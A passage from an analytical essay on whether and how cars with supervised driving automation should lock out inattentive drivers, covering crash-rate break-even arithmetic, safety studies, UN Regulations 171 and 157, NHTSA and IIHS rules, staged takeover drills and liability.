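Withdrawing automation makes a driver safer only if that driver crashes less often driving by hand than supervising. Ben, an invented driver, supervises badly. Over a million miles, his car's software makes 20 errors that need correction, and he misses 25 percent of them. If, for simplicity, every missed error causes a crash, he has five crashes. Driving by hand, he would have four, twice Templeton's figure for ordinary drivers, so withdrawing the automation prevents one crash per million miles.

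Now suppose an update halves the number of errors to ten. Ben still misses a quarter of them and has 2.5 crashes. He would still have four by hand, so withdrawing the automation adds 1.5 crashes. The break-even point is where:

errors × share missed = crashes when driving by hand

For Ben, the break-even rate is 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16 software errors per million miles. Withdrawal helps only if the software makes more errors than that.

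The result depends on the driver, as the next table shows.

| Invented driver | Errors missed | Crashes per million miles by hand | Break-even errors per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 25% | 4 | 16 |
| Ben when very tired | 50% | 8 | 16 |
| An attentive driver | 5% | 2 | 40 |

Tiredness makes Ben worse at both driving and supervising the software, so it doesn't necessarily change which he should do. If it doubles his crash rate at both, the break-even point stays the same. He would be much safer if the lockout persuaded him to stop and rest.

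The assumption that every missed error causes a crash is also pessimistic. If only one missed error in ten caused a crash, as in the earlier drill example, Ben's break-even point would rise to 160 errors per million miles. Ben would then be safer supervising software that made 20 errors per million miles than driving by hand, even though he supervises badly.

Deterrence can reverse the result. Suppose the software makes ten errors per million miles, so that suspending Ben adds 1.5 crashes per million miles. Nine other drivers each cover the same distance as Ben and miss 10 percent of the errors. If Ben's suspension, or the rule behind it, makes them careful enough to miss only 8 percent, each has 0.8 crashes instead of one. Together they avoid 1.8 crashes, slightly more than the 1.5 added. If their miss rate falls only to 9 percent, they avoid 0.9 crashes, and the rule causes more crashes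 than it prevents.

Ben may also supervise better after a suspension. If he drives 200 miles during a week's suspension, the added risk is 0.0003 crashes. Suppose he then misses 20 percent of errors instead of 25, which prevents half a crash per million miles. This improvement offsets the added risk after 600 miles, or three weeks of driving, but not if he relapses after a week. This is a reason to prefer short suspensions with some retraining to a permanent ban, which leaves Ben no chance to use what he has learned.

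A company could estimate some of these numbers. Its records of drivers correcting the car show how many errors they catch, and takeover drills could show what share they miss. But if Ben failed five drills out of 20, his true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent. His break-even point would then be between about 8 and 46 errors per million miles, which is too wide a range to tell whether he should drive by hand. The company could make a better estimate for a large group of drivers with similar records, but a drill that tests only lane drifts would still show little about missed obstacles.

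### Better software, worse supervision

The example with ten errors assumed that Ben's supervision stayed the same when the software improved. Koopman argues that this is unlikely. His argument concerns safety drivers in test vehicles, but it applies at least as well to owners, who have less training.

If the car fails moderately often, the supervisor expects another failure soon and stays alert. The main dangers are that the supervisor will react wrongly or eventually get tired. If failures become infrequent, the supervisor loses focus while the car is still failing often enough to be dangerous. Koopman calls this the valley of degraded supervision, which is similar to Templeton's valley of danger. If failures are rarer still, even a fairly disengaged supervisor may be enough, particularly if the car can detect most of its own failures and alert the supervisor in time.

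The next table adds invented miss rates to the break-even example. Driving by hand still leads to four crashes per million miles.

| Errors per million miles | Share missed | Crashes with automation | Effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 | Adds 1 crash |
| 20 | 25% | 5 | Prevents 1 crash |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | Prevents 1 crash |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | Adds 2.4 crashes |

In this example, halving the errors from 20 to 10 brings no benefit because drivers miss twice the share of them. Withdrawing automation helps in the middle of the range but does harm at both ends, so a company can't keep the same lockout rule through years of updates.

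Koopman's curves are hypothetical too. He shows that better software could make a supervised car more dangerous, but not that it has done so in any particular model. Still, he is right to warn against relaxing supervision simply because the software has improved. To justify monitoring attention less strictly in the faster profiles of version 15, Tesla would need evidence that crashes fall even after drivers have adapted to the better software.

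Mueller reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Because these taxis don't rely on a supervisor's attention, the result doesn't show how safe a supervised car is with an inattentive owner.

### Does supervised automation prevent crashes?

The best independent studies have found no convincing evidence that supervised automation prevents many crashes, so they give little reason to think that withdrawing it would cause many more. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crash rates in 17 US states for Nissan and BMW cars with different driver assistance features. The comparison covered rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways and similar roads, where supervised automation should help most.

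According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. The reduction was 54 percent for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control and 62 percent for those with Nissan's supervised automation.

But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely use the automation. Cicchino found that better headlights might explain this. Cars with the automation were more likely to have them, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, she found no significant reduction in lane-departure crashes. She also cites research that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise.

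Cicchino knew which features each car had but not whether they were on at the time of a crash. If drivers seldom used the automation, the average could have hidden a real benefit. The cars also dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer software may do better. In July 2026, the president of IIHS said in WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* that these systems can improve safety, but that he worried about distraction. This was more favourable than his comment two years earlier, when he compared supervised automation to heated seats.

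Tesla claims a much larger benefit. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites the company's figure of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving on, compared with about 0.7 million for the United States as a whole. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the automation makes driving about seven times as safe, but several biases can inflate such a comparison.

Road type may explain part of the difference in crash rates between driving with and without Tesla's software. Cicchino notes that 26 percent of US miles in 2021 were on interstate highways, but only 10 percent of crashes. A car that drove only on interstates would therefore go 2.6 times as far between crashes as the national average, even if its software prevented none. Cicchino cites a study by Goodall that adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and found a smaller difference between driving with and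 without Autopilot than the company had reported. Road type can't be the whole explanation, since Tesla also reports a lower crash rate with Full Self-Driving on non-highway roads.

Drivers also choose when to use the automation. They may switch it off in heavy rain or take over at a difficult junction, so the most dangerous miles count as manual driving. The national average includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, while a recent Tesla has it whether or not Full Self-Driving is on. A fairer comparison would use the same cars and drivers on the same roads in similar weather.

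Suspensions can also bias the crash figures. When Ben and the nine other drivers all use software that makes ten errors per million miles, they have 11.5 crashes in ten million miles, or 1.15 per million. If the company suspends Ben and the others drive as before, the nine remaining users have one crash per million miles, so the automation looks 13 percent safer. But Ben has four crashes driving by hand, which brings the total for all ten drivers to 13. To judge a lockout rule, a company has to keep counting the crashes of the drivers it has locked out.

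Government crash reports have different problems. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 driver-assistance crashes that Tesla reported to US regulators for July 2026, up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes were fatal. Carmakers must report crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, which captures some cases where the driver took over at the last moment. But the count doesn't include the distance driven, so the rise could reflect more use. Tesla also withheld the description of each fatal crash, the software version and whether the car was on a road where the system was supposed to work.

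Comparing manufacturers' totals is no better. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share of the reports mainly to the size of its fleet, not necessarily to a higher risk per mile. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while a manufacturer that learns of crashes mainly from customers or lawyers will miss many minor ones. Among the reports that *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) analyses, 96 percent of one set of records based on automatically sent data came from Tesla and alleged no serious injury.

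None of these figures shows whether people who repeatedly fail to supervise crash less when they have to drive by hand, which is the most important question about lockouts. Nobody appears to have published crash rates for drivers before, during and after a suspension. Companies that impose suspensions already hold much of the data. They could compare drivers who reached the limit with drivers who stopped one failure short, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

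### Alternatives to full withdrawal

How the car withdraws automation matters as much as whether it does. A sudden handover is fast but rarely necessary. In another test-track experiment by Blanco and colleagues, 25 people were free to use a tablet while riding in a car that imitated conditional automation. They took control after 2.3 seconds on average when the alert was urgent, and after 17 seconds when it began with a message to prepare and a countdown. Everyone given the staged alert had control before the third of its four stages. At 30 m/s, a car travels 69 m in 2.3 seconds and 510 m in 17 seconds.

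The slower response is probably better for a lockout. The car is still driving normally, so the driver can put the phone down, look around and take the wheel without rushing. An urgent handover makes sense if the software is about to lose control, but otherwise it rushes the drivers who are least prepared to take over.

A controlled stop suits a driver who doesn't respond, but for one who is awake it adds danger without much benefit. The car could instead offer to continue to the next exit or service area while monitoring the driver closely, then lock the driver out of the automation once the car is parked. This would extend the automation for someone who has just misused it, so the extension should end if the driver looks away again.

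The car could also let the driver finish the trip and withhold the automation on the next one. A driver who was tired at midnight would then drive by hand the following morning, probably after some sleep. But the delay weakens the lesson, and a poor supervisor keeps overseeing the automation for the rest of the trip. This penalty suits a driver who has had several minor failures but is now paying attention.

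Another option is to keep the automation but allow less inattention. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a car might start its alerts earlier and escalate them faster for drivers who are repeatedly inattentive. That would shorten the periods of inattention that drivers had learned they could get away with. They have not tested this, and more reminders could annoy drivers who were already holding the wheel. It should work better with a sensor that rarely fails to detect hands on the wheel.

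If the car withdraws its automation, it should leave the crash avoidance features on, because the evidence for these is far stronger than for supervised automation. Mueller cites research in which forward collision warning with emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by half. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) describes a study of more than 700,000 crashes involving recent GM cars, in which emergency braking was associated with 57 percent fewer injury crashes and lane keep assist with 14 percent fewer. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that insurance data on Mazdas suggest the benefits add up when a car has several such features.

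Emergency braking also has none of the drawbacks that justify a lockout. It acts only when a crash is close, so it doesn't encourage the driver to stop watching the road. Turning it off would endanger other road users as well as the driver. If Ben, driving by hand, had six crashes per million miles without emergency braking instead of four with it, his break-even point would rise from 16 errors to 24, and withdrawing the automation would be harder to justify.

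The case for withdrawing adaptive cruise control is less clear. IIHS associates it with longer following distances and fewer lane changes, and a driver who uses it still has to steer. It is reasonable to leave on for a driver who has been looking at a phone, but a poor choice for one who has fallen asleep, because the car would hold its speed while nobody steered. If its camera can distinguish distraction from drowsiness, a car could leave cruise control available after a lockout for distraction and withdraw it after one for drowsiness.

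## What regulators and rating bodies require

Some authorities already require lockouts, although nobody has shown that suspending drivers who supervise poorly prevents crashes. In Europe, a carmaker must show an approval authority that a supervised system meets detailed rules before selling it. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator steps in later if it finds a safety defect. Neither approach appears to include a rule about takeover drills.

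### Regulation 171 on supervised automation

UN Regulation 171 covers supervised automation under the name "driver control assistance". The original text took effect in September 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). The EU added it to its own vehicle safety law a year later, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025).

The car must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. A driver must look back at the road for at least 200 milliseconds before the car treats them as attentive again. Carmakers also need a strategy for drivers who repeatedly glance away briefly, as the Model 3 drivers learned to do, but they can choose the strategy. The rating body Euro NCAP also distinguishes one long distraction from repeated short ones in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* protocol.

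When the driver looks away from the road above 10 km/h, the car has five seconds to ask them to look back. If they don't, it must strengthen the request with sound or vibration by eight seconds after they looked away, and by 13 seconds it must tell them to take control. By 18 seconds it must begin a safe stop. Carmakers can make the car act sooner or skip stages. At 30 m/s, a car that used all the time allowed would travel 540 m before it began to stop, compared with 330 m for the invented ladder described earlier.

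The limits for hands off the wheel are looser. The first reminder can come after five seconds, or ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. Sound or vibration has to follow within ten seconds, and the stop within another ten.

The UN lockout rule is weak. The car must refuse to reactivate the automation until the driver restarts the car, but only after prolonged inattention has triggered more than one emergency stop. A driver could therefore ignore every warning until the car begins its first emergency stop, then take over and legally switch the automation back on. Tesla's own rules are stricter, locking the driver out after the first such failure. The original UN text does not require a penalty lasting days.

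Carmakers must give drivers free, non-technical information about the system's limits, how it monitors them and how to override it. They must not mislead customers about what the car can do. But drivers don't have to pass a test. The drafters concede that no authority can guarantee drivers read or understand the material, and that current monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is mentally disengaged.

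### How the UN rules are changing

The first set of amendments allowed cars to start manoeuvres themselves and skip some requests to hold the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Countries adopted a second set in June 2026, according to the site's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Amendments adopted in March 2026 were due to take effect in October, so the June set will probably apply from early 2027.

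*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European road safety group ETSC, describes the main change. A car will be able to overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere. ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road without being ready to act. The crashes in the Volvo experiments support this objection.

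The new text also strengthens driver monitoring and requires carmakers to report safety-critical incidents. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring supervised cars too close to automated ones, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, but did not say whether such evidence existed.

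Drivers can avoid the risk of a strikeout by switching the automation off before using a phone. A separate UN regulation, which countries adopted in 2026, may help with this weakness of lockouts. It covers systems that warn drivers who look away from the road for too long. These systems also work during manual driving, so a driver who had switched the automation off would still get a warning. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* traces the regulation to an existing EU rule.

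### Regulation 157 on conditional automation

UN Regulation 157 requires a car with conditional automation to check whether the driver is available to take over. The car monitors for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it cannot confirm at least two kinds of sign within 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

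Under Regulation 157, the car must escalate an unanswered takeover request within four seconds, and it must normally wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins a controlled stop. After that stop, the driver must restart the car to reactivate the automation. Regulation 157 therefore requires a lockout after the first failure that ends in a stop, whereas the original Regulation 171, which covers supervised cars, allows one such failure without a lockout. Supervised cars seem to need the stricter rule, because they depend much more on the driver's attention.

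### Tesla's approval in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 under Regulation 171. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that an EU-wide vote was expected in October.

A system that fully complied with Regulation 171 would not normally need such a vote, because countries that apply a UN regulation recognize each other's approvals. Tesla said in 2025 that it would also seek an EU exemption for functions the rules did not yet cover. A member state can grant such an exemption for its own territory, and others can accept it while the EU decides.

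Popa reports that the Dutch authority kept its safety reasoning secret at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore cannot check how it judged the driver monitoring, or what evidence it used to conclude that drivers would supervise the car well enough.

### The United States

No federal safety standard appears to require cars with supervised self-driving software to monitor their drivers. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to write a rule requiring technology that detects impaired drivers. The rule could have brought monitoring into all new cars, but the agency missed the November 2024 deadline. NHTSA's main power over driver monitoring is to seek a recall when it thinks a system creates an unreasonable safety risk.

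NHTSA used this power in the Autopilot recall of December 2023. Tesla's software update introduced suspensions, made the alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering. When NHTSA closed the underlying investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

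NHTSA immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The inquiry was still open in October 2025. Its outcome matters for lockouts generally, though the effect of suspensions would be hard to separate from that of the new alerts.

That same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. The agency asked, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene. Neither better attention nor takeover drills can help if the driver has too little time to correct the car's mistake.

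Another investigation concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026 over concerns that the software might not warn drivers when poor visibility impaired its cameras. A driver can see the fog but may not know that it is affecting the cameras.

Popa also describes two fatal crashes in October 2025, in which 2020 Model 3s stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona and other vehicles hit them. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that a driver assistance system was on, but withheld the description of each crash and the software version. The published reports don't show why the cars stopped, but it might have been because their drivers had stopped responding. If so, the last step of an escalation ladder would have contributed to the deaths, which would be a strong reason for cars to leave the lane before stopping.

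### China's standard

China is preparing a mandatory standard for what it calls combined driver assistance. Its industry ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would apply to new models from 2027 and require cars to monitor drivers' hands and gaze. In January 2026, China's representative at the UN talks said the country was still developing the standard and was watching Regulation 171 closely.

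A national standard would go beyond the original Regulation 171 if it required carmakers to train owners before they first use the automation, or required cars to block repeat offenders for longer than a single drive. Either requirement would bring the rules closer to Templeton's proposal, although neither would require a staged error.

### The IIHS test

IIHS has no legal power, but its ratings can influence buyers and carmakers. *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes how IIHS tries to defeat a car's monitoring. Testers cover the camera with foil, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face and strap an ankle weight to the steering wheel to imitate the force of a hand. The driver also holds a foam block the size of a phone. IIHS runs most of the tests three times and uses the worst result.

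In the main escalation test, the driver looks down at the centre of the steering wheel and holds a foam block in both hands while a second person watches the road. If the car begins to slow within 35 seconds, the driver lets it slow by 10 mph and then ends the test.

The table compares what IIHS requires for its top rating in the relevant categories with the original Regulation 171.

| Event after the driver looks away | Regulation 171 | IIHS top rating |
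|---|---|---|
| First alert, normally using two kinds of signal | Within 5 s | Within 10 s |
| Stronger alert | Within 8 s | Within 20 s |
| Emergency slowdown begins | Within 18 s | Within 35 s |
| Lockout for the rest of the drive | Required after a second emergency response | Required after the first slowdown |

IIHS is more lenient on time but stricter on the lockout. It wants the car to keep steering until the driver has taken over, then keep the automation off until the driver restarts the car. After the escalation test, IIHS asks the carmaker whether the car has a lockout and how it works, but it doesn't test the lockout on the road.

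A car can also receive the top overall rating, "good", without a lockout. A car that slows down and calls for help but has no lockout gets five demerits, and a "good" rating allows up to nine. A car without any driver monitoring automatically gets the lowest rating, "poor".

IIHS published the first ratings in March 2024 and gave none of the 14 systems a good rating. It rated Lexus's Teammate acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and one Nissan system marginal, and the other 11 poor. Those 11 included Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but IIHS tested them with software from before the December 2023 recall, so the ratings are an unreliable guide to Tesla's current monitoring.

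This protocol gives carmakers no credit for takeover drills, but one of its tests suits such drills. The driver steers gently to one side of the lane and lets go, and the car scores highest if its lane centring stays on throughout. A car that passes already lets the driver correct a drift without switching off the automation.

### Would a staged error be allowed?

No authority appears to have ruled on staged errors, so their regulatory status must be inferred from rules written for other purposes. In Europe, the most relevant rules are in the original Regulation 171.

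A supervised system "shall" help keep the car in a stable position in its lane. In the rules, "shall" marks a requirement that a car must always meet, and "shall aim to" marks one that circumstances may prevent it from meeting. A drift that takes the car 65 cm off centre is hard to call stable, even if the car turns back 20 cm before the line. A carmaker could argue that the software controls the car's position throughout, and that the rules allow it to adjust that position to keep the car controllable. An approval authority could reasonably reply that the drill moves the car for a reason other than controllability.

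The recovery in the earlier example would be well within Regulation 171's limit on sudden steering. The regulation limits how quickly sideways acceleration can change to an average of 5 m/s³ over half a second. Even if the software applied the full 0.5 m/s² at once, the average would be only 1 m/s³.

Templeton's version, in which the car may go a few inches over the line, would be much harder to approve. The software must not cross a lane marking unintentionally, and an intentional crossing, as in a drill, would probably count as a manoeuvre, which has stricter rules. The car would have to use its indicator and, because it starts the manoeuvre itself, give the driver enough notice to react, at least three seconds where possible. The example drift takes only 3.4 seconds to reach the line, so the notice would ruin the test. The car also couldn't start the manoeuvre if it had detected that the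 driver was disengaged, which would exclude many of the drivers the drill is meant to catch.

The drill in which the car closes the gap to the vehicle ahead has different problems. The system must aim to keep an appropriate distance from other road users and to help the driver follow national rules on following distance. A carmaker can satisfy the second requirement by always displaying the chosen headway, or by telling the driver at the start if it is below two seconds. A display of 2.5 seconds would mislead the driver if the car were deliberately closing to 1.5 seconds.

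A practice handover is the easiest drill to reconcile with Regulation 171, because the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance. But if the driver doesn't respond to the car's ordinary instruction to take control, and the car judges that they are still disengaged, it has to begin a safe stop. Failing a harmless drill could therefore leave the car stopped in traffic. A separate practice message might avoid this, but the car's messages also have to be unambiguous. Regulation 157 creates the same problem for conditional automation, where an unanswered takeover request ends in a controlled stop.

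The best legal argument for drills rests on a general duty in Regulation 171. If a driver has given no input for a long time, the car needs a way to assess whether they are disengaged. The carmaker chooses the method, which could be a takeover drill. But a general duty probably wouldn't excuse breaking a specific rule about lane position, so a carmaker would do better to ask for an exemption or an amendment.

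In the United States, a carmaker could release staged errors without prior federal approval, but NHTSA could then treat them as a defect. In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because Full Self-Driving was designed to roll through some stop signs at low speed. The recall suggests that calling an error deliberate would not protect a carmaker, especially if the car broke a traffic law. State laws generally require drivers to stay within their lane as far as practicable, which again favours a drift that turns back before the line.

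A staged drift could also lower a car's IIHS score. Lane-departure warnings would have to stay silent during the drill, and IIHS wants them to work about as well with the automation on as with it off.

### Who would answer for a crash during a drill

Under Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. That makes sense when the software makes an ordinary mistake that the driver was supposed to catch, but less sense when the company created the danger on purpose. If a drill made a car drift towards a motorcyclist its sensors had missed, the company would have difficulty blaming the driver for failing to correct it.

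Courts can already divide blame for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot was reaching for a dropped phone. A jury would probably assign a larger share to a company that had programmed the car to leave its path. In Europe, new product liability rules apply to products sold from December 2026 and explicitly cover software. An injured person would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

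Other cases would be harder to decide. During a drill, a startled driver might oversteer into a barrier when the car would have corrected the drift safely. The company could argue that the drill was safe and the driver overreacted, and the driver could reply that some people were bound to react that way. Another driver might ignore a real error because earlier ones had been tests. The log could show which error was real, but not whether the drills had taught the driver to wait.

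An owner can consent to drills when switching on the automation, but that consent doesn't bind a friend who borrows the car, a passenger or anyone in the next lane. So companies would probably need insurance that covers these people regardless of how the owner performed.

Drill records could also create a duty to act. If a company knows that a driver has failed five of twenty drills and leaves the automation on, it would find it difficult to argue that a later crash was unforeseeable. If it locks the driver out of the automation and the driver then crashes while driving by hand, it could face a claim that the automation would have prevented the crash. The second claim seems weaker, because people are normally expected to drive their own cars. A cautious legal department might therefore favour strict lockouts even where they make crashes more likely.
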